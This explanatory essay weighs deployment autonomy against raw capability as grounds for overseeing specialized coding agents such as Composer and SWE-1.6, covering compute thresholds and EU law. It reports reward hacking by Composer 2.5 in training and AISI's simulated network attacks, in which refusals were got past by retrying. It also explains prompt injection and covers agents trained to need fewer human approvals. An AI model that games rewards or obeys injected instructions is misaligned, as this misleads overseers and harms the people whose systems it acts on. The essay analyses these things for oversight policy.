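# Deployment autonomy and raw capability as grounds for overseeing specialized AI agent models

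## Specialized agent models and what overseeing them means

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal by taking a series of actions with tools, such as running commands or editing files. Many agents run on general-purpose language models from a handful of large developers, but some software companies now train their own specialized agent models, mostly for writing code. A specialized agent model is one that its maker has trained, or trained further, for agent work in one field or product. Examples include the Composer series from Cursor, which makes a popular AI code editor, and the SWE series from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin and the editor Windsurf.

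Suppose a company of this sort releases a new coding model that will run inside other people's systems from the first day. Someone has to decide how much oversight it gets. A regulator may have to decide which legal duties apply, a bank may have to decide whether its programmers can use the model and with what access, and the developer may have to decide what to test before release. Oversight means testing, documentation, approval of actions, monitoring, incident reporting and outside review, whether required by law or voluntary.

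Much of the disagreement is about how to weigh raw capability against deployment autonomy. Raw capability is what a model can do when tested, regardless of its permissions in use. Deployment autonomy is how far an agent acts in a real environment without a person directing or approving its steps. Capability comes mostly from training, which takes months and many chips, while whoever installs an agent can change its autonomy in an afternoon by altering a setting. The two are easy to confuse because more capable models tend to get more freedom.

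### From a request to an executed command

The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) includes a coding task from Cursor's own engineering work. An engineer complains that a scoring job ends with the message "failed after 3 attempts", although the second and third attempts succeeded. In a few lines, the engineer names a file, points to the production logs and asks for a fix.

The model itself never touches the file or the logs. It takes in text and generates text, and the rest is the work of the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, instructions, memory and limits. The harness first assembles a prompt out of a system message, the format for tool calls, information on recent files, earlier messages and the task. The model then generates an action, which is text containing one or more tool calls, for instance a search for the name of the failing function.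 The harness runs the search and adds the result to the text, and the model generates its next action with that result in view. In the report's notation, each action is a sample from

$$\pi_\theta(a_i \mid x, a_1, y_1, \dots, a_{i-1}, y_{i-1})$$

where $x$ is the prompt, the $a$'s are the earlier actions, the $y$'s are what the tools returned, and $\pi_\theta$ is the model with its trained parameters $\theta$. Anything a tool returns, a log line or a web page, therefore bears on what the agent does next. The whole chain is a rollout, and its outcome is the final state of the environment, most often a set of changed files.

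In this case the agent has to compare the code with the logs, ignore some unrelated warnings, and trace the fault to a build tool that mistranslates one line, so that an old error carries over into later retries. Suppose it then generates a shell command to install another version of the build tool. Whether the command runs depends on the agent's permissions, meaning the access and actions someone has granted it. When Cursor released version 2.0 of its editor, shell commands in its sandboxed macOS terminals could read and write files in the workspace but could not access the internet, according to The Decoder's *Cursor 2.0 shifts to in-house AI with Composer model and parallel agents*. In that sandbox the download would fail, but the agent could still edit files in the workspace. On a machine with network access and automatic approval, the same command from the same model would install the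 software.

The permissions also determine how bad a mistake can get. A programmer can undo a wrong edit under version control in seconds, but may never recover a deleted production database that has no backup. Reversibility describes whether anyone can undo an action's effect, and how much effort or money that takes.

One task can involve many such actions. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports 33 steps per task for that model on a recent version of the company's benchmark. The tools also go well beyond search and edit. Cursor's documentation page *Composer 2.5* lists terminal commands, web search, browser control, edits that the product applies automatically, and clarifying questions that the agent can ask the user "while continuing to work in the background".

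### Composer 2 and Composer 2.5

Cursor built Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, a general model from the developer Moonshot. Kimi K2.5 has open weights, meaning that anyone can download its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It has 1.04 trillion parameters, the usual measure of a model's size, of which 32 billion are active at a time. Cursor first continued the pretraining on data that was mostly code. It then applied reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts a problem several times, a scoring procedure rates each attempt, and training adjusts the parameters to make the better attempts more likely.

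Cursor ran that training inside virtual machines, in close copies of its real product with equivalent tools and the same harness. Internet traffic from those machines had to pass through an internal proxy that enforced rules on each request "to limit any external impact" (*Composer 2 Technical Report*). So during training, the developer restricted what the agent could do. Once the model is in use, customers decide much of what it is allowed to do.

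Composer 2.5 has the same base. Cursor trained it on 25 times as many synthetic tasks, many of which ask the agent to rebuild a feature deleted from a working codebase. In one task the agent found a leftover cache file and reverse-engineered its format to recover the deleted function signature. In another it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a third-party interface. Both are examples of reward hacking, in which a model collects reward by a route the designers did not intend. Cursor caught them with agentic monitoring tools. Neither case did any harm, but both show a coding model recovering information that the people who set the task believed they had removed, which counts against the claim that such a model is too limited to need oversight.

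The published scores look like this, in percent:

| Benchmark | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 61.7 | 69.3 | 69.4 | 82.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 73.7 | 79.8 | 80.5 | 77.8 |
| CursorBench v3.1, default effort | 52.2 | 63.2 | 61.6 | 59.2 |
| CursorBench v3.1, higher effort | – | – | 64.8 | 64.3 |

Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Multilingual are public, while CursorBench is an internal set of tasks that Cursor takes from its engineers' sessions, updates and scores. Cursor has decent reasons for using its own benchmark, since public ones leak into training data and have small tasks. The median CursorBench task changes 181 lines of code, against 7 to 10 in the two SWE-bench sets that Cursor compared. But Cursor also sells the model that it is testing. Scores from different versions of CursorBench also aren't comparable. Composer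 2 scored 61.3 on CursorBench-3 and 52.2 on v3.1, and Composer 2.5 scored 63.2 on v3.1 and 56.1 on v3.2. Both scores fell because the tasks changed, not the models.

The effort rows differ in inference compute, the computation a model uses while it is working, after training. A higher effort setting uses more of it. This raises GPT-5.5's CursorBench score by about five points, enough to move it from behind Composer 2.5 to just ahead.

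Scores also depend on the harness. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.3 Codex scored 64.8 in Cursor's harness, while OpenAI reported 77.3. Some of the gap, but probably not most of it, comes from three tasks that OpenAI's safety filters blocked and Cursor scored as zero. A capability score therefore describes a model in a particular harness at a particular effort setting.

### SWE-1.5 and SWE-1.6

Cognition worked in much the same way. *Introducing SWE-1.5*, by Teo, Jha and colleagues, describes a model with "hundreds of billions of parameters" that the company released in October 2025. Cognition started with an open-source model, which the post does not name, and trained it with reinforcement learning inside its own harness, Cascade. The team used the model, noticed problems in the harness, changed the tools and prompts, and trained again. The model did better in Cascade than in other harnesses, where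 more of its tool calls failed.

SWE-1.5's main selling point was speed. The chip company Cerebras serves it at up to 950 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second, which Cognition says is 13 times the speed of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and six times that of the smaller Haiku 4.5.

SWE-1.6 followed in April 2026. *Introducing SWE 1.6* (Choudhury, Baronio and colleagues, 2026) gives serving speeds of 200 tokens per second for the free version and 950 for paying users, but no parameter count. A preview of the model used the same pretrained model as SWE-1.5, so SWE-1.6 is probably about the same size. The later estimate of speed and scale covers how high serving speeds affect a human reviewer.

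### Specialized, small and below the frontier

People who argue for light oversight of these models often describe them as specialized, small and non-frontier, but a model can be any one of these without being the others.

A model's specialization depends on what its maker trained it for, and its size is its number of parameters. A frontier model is one of the most capable general models of its time. Laws often use training compute as a proxy for frontier status, meaning the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations).

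Models of the same size can differ widely in ability. Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5 have the same number of parameters, but Composer 2 scored 61.3 on CursorBench-3 while Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0. Composer 2's extra training made the difference. The gain is smaller outside Cursor's own benchmark. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2 scored less than one point above the 73.0 that Moonshot reported for Kimi K2.5.

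SWE-1.5 is specialized but not small; Cognition calls it "frontier-size". Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, a coding model in Alibaba's Qwen family, is small. It has about 30 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active at a time, and Composer 2 is roughly 35 times as large. Cursor's researchers trained the Qwen model with their own recipe, including reinforcement learning, to study cheaply how the training stages affect each other. The recipe that produced Composer can therefore also be used on a model of that size, but anyone who uses "specialized agent model" to mean "small model" is describing something like Qwen3-Coder, not Composer.

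Whether Composer 2.5 was below the frontier depends on the test. The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* reported it level with two of the leading general models of the time, which is fair for CursorBench and SWE-bench Multilingual. On Terminal-Bench it trailed GPT-5.5 by more than 13 points. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* placed it third, behind Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, on several independent coding benchmarks, and ahead of them only on Cursor's own benchmark at default settings. It seems about right to say that Composer 2.5 was close to the frontier in coding when it was released. These scores don't measure ability in other areas, such as chemistry or persuasion, where a specialist could lag badly.

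The date matters because the comparison quickly becomes outdated. By 22 September 2026, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5, which led CursorBench at launch, according to Cursor's documentation. In late August, Cursor still rated Composer 2.5's intelligence as "Frontier" on that model's page.

### Cursor's new owner, and the Composer models still on offer

SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026 (Cursor, 2026). The product was renamed Grok Build on 30 November. According to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026), it kept the harness that had made Cursor popular and a choice of models from other makers, although OpenAI had planned to cut off access on 12 November and has extended it only temporarily.

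Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026), a log of changes to Cursor's documentation, shows that Cursor removed the pages for Composer 1.5 and Composer 2 on 8 July, leaving Composer 2.5. On 2 December, Exame's *Cursor vira Grok Build* (2026) reported that Composer was still among the house models in Grok Build's documentation, but did not give a version. The model on offer is most likely 2.5, so a decision about overseeing Composer is now, in practice, a decision about that version.

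A change of owner can change nearly everything about a model except its parameters. Composer 2.5 had already run in a second harness before the renaming, since xAI's *Composer 2.5* announced it for the earlier Grok Build, a separate terminal tool. The new product also increases deployment autonomy, because a user can give a task to an agent in the cloud and close the terminal while the agent keeps working. ITmedia's *SpaceX傘下のAIコーディングツール「Cursor」が「Grok Build」に刷新* (2026) describes an interface for managing dozens to hundreds of agents in parallel, and a command that imports permission settings in bulk from Claude Code, Anthropic's rival tool. Such changes can greatly increase scale of use, meaning how many users, sessions and actions a deployed agent has, without changing any capability score.

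### The forms of oversight and who carries them out

| Form | What it involves | Who usually does it |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Measuring ability and behavior before and after release | Developer; sometimes the deploying company or an outside evaluator |
| Documentation | Publishing what the model is, how it was made and where it fails | Developer |
| Approval of actions | Accepting or refusing a step before it takes effect | User, under rules that the deploying company sets |
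| Monitoring | Recording and reviewing what agents do | Deploying company, with tools from the developer |
| Incident reporting | Telling customers, authorities or the public about failures | Developer and deploying company |
| Outside review | Checking the other five from outside | Auditors, certifiers, regulators |

Besides accuracy, Cursor tests how the model handles ambiguous prompts, what it does when a user interrupts, and whether it leaves code alone when the user has only asked a question. But pre-release tests are less informative about later versions of a model, and Cursor says that it has used reinforcement learning on live user interactions to ship an improved version of Composer "multiple times a day".

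How often users must approve an agent's actions depends on the model as well as the permission settings. Cognition trained SWE-1.6 to use the terminal less, partly because users had to "manually accept commands", as Choudhury and colleagues put it, which interrupted the agent's work. This reduced the number of human approvals without any change to permissions. It is hard to tell whether it also made the product less safe, because the agent may have switched to tools that can do less damage than a terminal.

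A company's ability to monitor the agents it deploys depends mostly on what the developer builds and which plan the company buys. According to Tech Dev Notes, by September 2026 Cursor's documentation covered audit logs and an optional export of prompts and responses from its cloud agents. The documentation also described recordings of shell commands and browser sessions for Grok Bot, a persistent agent with its own cloud computer. Only the enterprise plan let administrators enforce "Auto-review" on those bots, so a small firm on a cheaper plan could not impose it on its staff.

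Cursor's voluntary account of its reward hacking resembles incident reporting, though the events took place in training and harmed nobody. In August 2026, the company announced that it had earned AIUC-1, an outside certification for agent security and reliability.

Responsibility for one product can be spread over several firms. Moonshot trained Composer's base model, Cursor did the rest of the training, SpaceX owns the result, and each customer decides what the agent may access. A regulator can make any of the six forms of oversight compulsory but has to specify which of these parties is responsible for it.

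### Two positions

One position holds that specialized agent models need little oversight. On this view, the harms that justify heavy duties, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, depend on raw capability, and a model weaker than the best ones adds little to what a malicious user can already get. Skilled evaluators are scarce, so they should spend their time on the most capable models, where new dangers appear first. Programmers also have good habits for catching a coding model's mistakes, such as reviewing changes, running tests and keeping old versions. Duties designed for the largest laboratories would be harder for smaller companies to meet and might drive them out of the market, which would leave customers with fewer and more expensive models and do little for safety.

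The opposing position bases oversight on how an agent is deployed. An agent with the necessary permissions can delete a database or publish a password with one wrong command, even if it has no exceptional ability. On this view, risk depends on what the agent may do, how fast it acts, how many people use it and whether anyone can reverse the result. A frontier model in a sealed sandbox might then need less supervision than a weaker model with access to a production system, and an agent that takes millions of actions a day will make even rare errors regularly. Proponents would set the level of oversight according to permissions and use, and would ask the same questions about Composer, SWE-1.6 and a model as small as Qwen3-Coder.

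## The case for light oversight of models below the frontier

The case for light oversight combines claims from different groups. Researchers on AI law defend training compute as a way to find the models that deserve scrutiny. Companies that build agents hold that existing law and ordinary security practice can deal with most of the rest. Together, these claims support a policy in which regulators use training compute to identify models that could do large-scale harm, concentrate on those, and leave oversight of companies like Cursor or Cognition to customers, contracts and the courts. The researchers don't go that far, because they never claim that the models this filter leaves out need no rules.

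### Raw capability and a simulated network attack

Light oversight of models below the frontier is based on the idea that only a very capable model can do the worst damage. In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2025) include cyberattacks and the development of chemical and biological weapons among such harms. They see no reason for now to set a compute threshold low enough to include smaller general-purpose models, because these "have not yet posed extreme risks".

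Some of the best evidence that capability matters comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models. It built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", with about 20 machines in four separate sections. A complete attack takes 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full control of the network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. AISI ran each model ten times, with up to 100 million tokens per run. It published the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* in April 2026 and *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* in May.

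| Model | Report | Complete attacks in 10 runs | Average steps completed, of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April | 0 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | 3 | 22 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 6 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 3 | – |

Opus 4.6 was among the strongest models at hacking when Anthropic released it in February 2026. On average it got halfway through the attack, and it never finished in ten runs. Two months later, Mythos Preview finished in six of ten. If two models were equally good, a split that uneven would turn up in only about one comparison in a hundred, though a difference between 3 and 6 could easily be luck.

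The models had a lot of help. AISI told them to attack, started them inside the network, and left out the defenders and security tools that a well-run company would have. It also didn't penalize them for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once someone had given it access. It could not tell how the model would do against well-defended ones.

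The premise holds up well for this type of harm. Someone who wants to take over a network gets much more from the best model than from one that is a couple of months older. Even high capability may not be enough to cause a disaster. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* (2026) discusses the sceptics' point that no cyber catastrophe followed the launch of GPT-5.5, even though it matches Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks.

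### Training compute as a first filter

If capability matters this much, a regulator needs to know which models have it, preferably before release. Training compute has the advantage that a developer can work it out in advance. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, gives a common rule of thumb:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

Here $C$ is the number of operations, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens of training data. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens, so the estimate is $6 \times (4.05 \times 10^{11}) \times (1.5 \times 10^{13})$, or about $3.6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. The developer knows $N$ and $D$ before training starts.

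In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue that training compute is cheap to calculate and that cloud providers can check it without seeing the developer's code or data. It is also hard to evade, because a developer who cuts the computation without improving the method ends up with a worse model. Training cost rises with compute, so a high threshold leaves out most start-ups and university groups. At Heim and Koessler's prices, a training run of $10^{25}$ operations costs about $7 million in chip time and one of $10^{26}$ about $70 million. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) says that laws use the measure, despite its faults, mainly because it makes potentially dangerous systems easy to spot in advance.

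Pistillo and colleagues give several reasons for not relying only on direct tests of each model's abilities, though such tests would be more precise. Developers and researchers have not agreed on a standard set of tests. Small changes in a prompt can change a score, and an evaluator can influence the result by choosing the methods. A developer also learns the result only after paying for the training. Showing that a model lacks an ability is also much harder than showing that it has one.

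Training compute is only an indirect measure of risk. Heim and Koessler explain that compute correlates with loss (the model's error in predicting its data), loss correlates with capability, and capability correlates with risk. None of these correlations is tight, and they call compute a "very crude proxy".

Figures from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, show how crudely training compute measures capability. Its Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into one score. GPT-4 scores 126 and took an estimated $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP to train. Kimi K2.5, the model from which Cursor built Composer, scores 148 and took about $5.8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, a little over a quarter as much. Grok 4, from xAI, scores 147 and took an estimated $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, 86 times as much as Kimi K2.5.

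Better training methods probably explain most of the difference from GPT-4, which is almost three years older than Kimi K2.5, and Heim and Koessler expect regulators to update their thresholds as methods improve. The difference from Grok 4 is harder to explain this way, since Grok 4 came out only about six months before Kimi K2.5. Epoch labels its compute figure for Grok 4 speculative, but even if the true number were ten times smaller, Kimi K2.5 would have reached the same score with about an eighth of the compute. Osogami, who criticizes compute measures, still accepts that training compute predicts the performance of most existing language models fairly reliably. That seems right for separating very large models from very small ones, but doubtful for a model in the middle like Composer's base.

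Training compute thresholds are known to miss some specialized models. Pistillo and colleagues warn that models trained with little compute could be dangerous in fields such as biology and chemistry, and that the market may shift towards smaller and more specialized models. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, allowed for this by setting a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

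For these reasons, both groups of researchers treat a compute threshold as a filter that selects models for closer study. Heim and Koessler add that most requirements in a complete legal framework should not depend on training compute. A model below the threshold has avoided one kind of scrutiny, but nobody has shown that it is safe.

### Ability gained after training

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, rejects even this limited use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her as calling fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" and lists ways developers can make a model more capable with little or no extra training compute. They can let a model reason for longer, have it produce several answers and keep the best, or use distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the output of a stronger one. They can also fine-tune an existing model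 (train it further), typically with less than 1% of the compute of the original training. Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker's paper "lacks nuance" about what thresholds are for. A filter can work without measuring risk exactly, as long as it misses few dangerous models.

How many it misses depends partly on inference compute. AISI normally allows a model 2.5 million tokens for each of its shorter security tasks. Under that limit, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt. Without the limit, the same model, with the same training compute, also solved the sixth on every attempt. AISI used a simple harness and believes a stronger one would raise the scores. GPT-5.3 Codex likewise scored differently in Cursor's harness than in OpenAI's.

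Further training can add even more. Heim and Koessler estimate that fine-tuning and other improvements after the main training run can add as much capability as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, and Pistillo and colleagues put the range at 5- to 30-fold. For Kimi K2.5, trained with $5.8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, a fivefold gain would be equivalent to $2.9 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, more than GPT-4 used, and a twentyfold gain to $1.2 \times 10^{26}$. These figures are illustrative, since the released Kimi K2.5 already includes some of the improvements. Pistillo and colleagues suggest a safety buffer, meaning a threshold low enough to allow for later gains. But allowing for a thirtyfold gain would make the threshold thirty times lower, so it would cover many of the small developers it was supposed to spare.

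A regulator might also try counting inference compute. Osogami, whose concern is human extinction, thinks this would fail for advanced agents. Researchers know much less about how ability grows with inference compute than with training compute, and the growth depends on the task and the model. Several people can run copies of one agent in parallel, perhaps without knowing about each other. An agent can also reuse the results of one run in another, so it is unclear where a run ends. If an agent keeps learning, training and inference happen together, and Cursor's frequent updates of Composer from live use already come fairly close to that. Osogami would instead limit how long an agent may act on its own.

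Cheap inference also allows repeated attempts. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the cost of a 100-million-token run on the simulated network at about $85 for Opus 4.6 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. For the price of one run with Opus 4.6, an attacker could make 71 with V4-Pro. Suppose the cheaper model had a 2% chance of completing some attack. The probability of at least one success in 71 independent attempts would be

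$$1 - 0.98^{71} \approx 0.76$$

The 2% figure is invented, and if the true chance of success is zero, repeated attempts don't help. On the simulated network, V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model that was already behind the frontier. A real company might also notice the first few failed attempts.

AISI found that recent models benefit disproportionately from larger token budgets. Opus 4.6 had the same 100 million tokens as Mythos Preview but got only halfway on average. Inference compute seems to widen a strong model's lead more than it helps a weak one catch up. If that continues, raw capability will remain a useful guide to which models can carry out a long attack, even though training compute becomes a worse guide to raw capability.

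### What the base developer's tests cover

Composer and the SWE models began as models that someone else had trained and presumably tested. Heim and Koessler make a limited version of the argument that this testing is enough. They think repeating capability tests on every fine-tuned version is impractical, and unnecessary for minor variations if someone has already evaluated the pretrained model. They would have developers retest periodically, and whenever the changes amount to a new model family.

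By that standard, Composer needs its own tests, because Cursor's training produced too large a gain on the company's own benchmark to count as a minor variation. Smaller changes can matter too. The first version of Mythos Preview could not complete AISI's other simulated network, "Cooling Tower", which centers on industrial control systems. The newer version completed it in 3 of 10 runs, and AISI said that its estimate of frontier capabilities can change noticeably with later versions of a single model.

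The argument also depends on how careful the base model's developer was, which in Composer's case is Moonshot. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have tested a later Moonshot model, Kimi K3. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* (2026), its safeguards did not block offensive cyber operations or the development of exploits, which are working attacks on software flaws. Composer is built on the earlier Kimi K2.5, so this is weak evidence about Composer itself, but it fits a wider pattern. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* (2026) describes open-weight models as a few months behind the best on capability and far behind on safety. AISI also notes that anyone who has a model's weights can often easily undo its training to refuse harmful requests.

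Moonshot could not have tested Composer in Cursor's harness, because Composer did not exist yet. Regulators can use tests of a base model to learn something about its knowledge of chemistry or its skill at finding software flaws, but those tests can't show how a later version behaves with a terminal, a customer's files and different instructions.

### How long a model stays below the frontier

Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), according to Epoch AI. Its earlier estimate was three months and about 7 points. This lag matters for specialized agent models because companies such as Cursor build them on open-weight models and can soon use each improvement in those models.

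The four-month estimate of the gap may be too low. *How far behind are open models* (2026) compares public with private benchmarks and suggests that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though the data are imperfect and the outside services used to run open models may make them look worse. The lag also looks longer in cyber tasks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months in October 2026, when GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the leading open model. AISI had found a lag of four to seven months in July, down from six to ten for models released between January and September 2025.

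AISI based its July figure on two models, V4-Pro and GLM-5.2. On shorter tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On the simulated network, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The open-weight models had the same help as the others. They started with access to the network, had 100 million tokens per run and faced no defenders. When V4-Pro refused some of the shorter tasks, mostly in reverse engineering, AISI got past the refusals by retrying a few times. It made no special effort to maximize either model's performance, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

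AISI picked these two as candidates for the strongest open-weight model at hacking, so their results are a poor guide to a model the size of Qwen3-Coder. Epoch AI's table of general ability includes a closer match, Qwen 3.5 Flash, a hosted model with 35 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. It came out in February 2026 and scores 144.9. Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic's largest flagship model in August 2025, scores 144.7. The margins of error are several points wide, and general ability is not the same as skill at hacking. Still, a small model now seems able to match the general ability of a flagship from about half a year earlier.

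This makes an exemption for models below the frontier hard to write. If a law exempted anything weaker than the current best model, GLM-5.2 would qualify in June 2026, although on AISI's shorter tasks it matched a model that had been at the frontier in February. GLM-5.2 would arguably need more attention than Opus 4.6, since Anthropic can monitor Opus 4.6, ban abusive users and withdraw it, while nobody can recall downloaded weights. If the law instead fixed the limit at the ability of today's best model, open-weight models would reach it within months, and the small companies that build on them would soon lose their exemption.

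Supporters plausibly answer that the same ability becomes less dangerous as defenders catch up. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can act before others get similar abilities without the safeguards. Heim and Koessler include society's capacity to adapt among the factors for setting a threshold. An exemption that moves with the frontier is therefore reasonable if companies actually use the months of lag to fix their systems. A regulator would have to check that, probably more than once a year.

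### Existing law and ordinary security practice

At an April 2025 panel, Erica Finkle, AI policy director at Meta, argued that consumer protection law, contracts, industry rules and a company's own security tools can all limit agents. A.J. Bhadelia of the AI company Cohere agreed that existing law was the place to start, but said new rules might have to fill gaps. He said an agent inside a business "essentially becomes an extension of the enterprise's IT system" and falls under the same security and audit requirements. TechTarget's *AI companies claim existing rules can govern agentic AI* (2025) reported the discussion.

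Both companies have an interest in light rules, but the argument is persuasive for a bank. Banks already restrict access to production systems, keep logs and make backups, and they can apply all of this to an agent. A five-person start-up may have none of these safeguards. Bhadelia himself contrasted business agents with consumer agents, which may work in uncontrolled environments and have to handle unpredictable content. But a coding agent that searches the web also has to handle unpredictable content, even inside a bank.

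Others on the panel wanted more. Avijit Ghosh, a researcher at the AI platform Hugging Face, called for human control at every level of an agent's work. Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology asked how to assign responsibility and liability to people, and favored disclosure about how companies train their agents. She conceded that disclosure doesn't directly solve any particular problem, but thought it would leave policymakers better prepared to respond.

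Liability helps the case for light oversight because it applies to models of any size. Heim and Koessler say that tort law (the law of compensation for harm) and criminal law should not depend on compute thresholds. A company that expects to pay for damage also has a reason to prevent it. Liability works less well when nobody can tell who was at fault. If Composer deletes a customer's records, the cause might be Moonshot's base model, Cursor's training, a setting that SpaceX changed after the purchase, or the customer's own decision to give the agent write access.

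Relying on training compute could even make such a case harder to win. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that courts might use it as an indicator of whether harm was foreseeable. That makes sense for a giant model that helps someone build a weapon. But the developer of a small agent could argue that nobody would have expected serious harm from so little compute, even though the relevant fact was that the agent had permission to delete the records.

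### Harms inside and outside the argument

The case for light oversight is strongest for deliberate misuse, because a second-best model adds little danger if the attacker can use a better one. But if developers restrict access to their strongest models and put safeguards on the next ones down, a weaker model without safeguards may be the best a criminal can get.

The case for light oversight of a coding model is also weaker for hacking than for chemistry. AISI treats software engineering as a skill related to cyber work, and Composer 2.5 was close to the frontier in coding when Cursor released it. If a quick check finds nothing alarming, it would be reasonable to skip expensive tests of whether such a model can help with biological weapons, but still test its ability to attack networks.

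Accidents are different, because a newly deployed agent adds its mistakes to those that other agents already make, whether or not a better model exists elsewhere. An agent also needs permissions more than skill to delete data, leak a password or pay the wrong supplier, so passing a test for dangerous capabilities would not make such mistakes less likely.

Lower capability might increase the number of accidents. Heim and Koessler point out that more capable models tend to be more accurate and harder to manipulate, which makes failures less likely, but people also use them more widely and rely on them more, which increases the harm failures can do. They say that the data needed to tell which effect is larger do not exist.

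Some deliberate attacks, like accidents, do not require a powerful model. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that a victim's agent will read, such as a web page or a comment in a file, and the agent follows them using the victim's permissions. An agent that is easy to fool is more useful to the attacker than a highly capable one, and a compute threshold would exempt many of the agents that are easiest to fool.

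## Checking a model against compute and company-size thresholds

Whether a compute threshold exempts an agent model depends on which law applies, who trained the model and how much computation the training took. Outsiders can usually only estimate the amount of computation. The European Union, California and New York all have such thresholds in law. On a rough estimate, Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 are above the main European threshold and below the American one.

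### The two compute figures in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, meaning the company that develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the European market under its own name. Heavier duties apply if the model has "systemic risk". The European Commission's *General FAQ*, which explains guidelines from July 2025, gives a compute figure for each level.

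A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than $10^{23}$ FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Developers typically use about that much compute to train a one-billion-parameter model on a large dataset, so almost any language model sold as a coding agent exceeds the threshold. The definition can still exclude a model above the threshold that lacks significant generality, or include a very versatile one below it. The provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

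Above the systemic-risk threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP, the Act presumes that a model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks and can try to rebut the presumption, for instance by arguing that the model is much weaker than the best ones. If the Commission rejects the argument, the heavier duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold. They include testing the model adversarially, reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents, and protecting the model against theft. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce all these duties with fines.

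The guidelines aren't binding. They describe how the Commission intends to apply the Act, but only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

### Retraining another company's model

Cursor built Composer on a Moonshot model, so either company could count as the provider. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, which its FAQ still followed in April 2026, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than one third of the original model's training compute. The Commission expects most fine-tuning to stay well below that threshold.

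Composer probably exceeds the limit of one third of the original model's training compute. After users discovered that Composer 2 was built on Kimi K2.5, Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice president of developer education, said that the base accounted for only about a quarter of the finished model's compute (The Indian Express, 2026). If so, Cursor used three times the original training compute, which is nine times the limit. For Composer 2.5, The Decoder reported that 85 percent of the compute budget went to additional training and reinforcement learning. If the remaining 15 percent was the base, Cursor used 5.7 times the original compute, which is 17 times the limit. These ratios can be calculated without knowing the number of operations.

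The rule applies only to downstream companies. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), any further training by the original provider, or on its behalf, is part of the same model's lifecycle and never creates a new model. If Moonshot had given Kimi K2.5 the same coding training, the result would legally still have been Kimi K2.5.

If a company doesn't know how much compute went into the model it started from, Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* explains that the limit becomes a third of $10^{25}$ FLOP if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of $10^{23}$ if it doesn't. For a base like Kimi K2.5, that would lower the limit from about $1.9 \times 10^{24}$ to $3.3 \times 10^{22}$, a factor of nearly 60. A developer in Cognition's position therefore has a good reason to find out, or at least reasonably estimate, how much compute was used to train its base model.

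The modifier's duties usually cover only the modification, such as the changes it made and the data it added. However, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* says that companies that modify a model with systemic risk must meet all the systemic-risk duties. Composer is harder to classify because the base model seems to be below $10^{25}$ and the finished model above it. The Act's preamble suggests adding the compute used for the modification to that used for the base model. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 111* describes the relevant quantity as cumulative and includes pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning.

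### California, New York and Illinois

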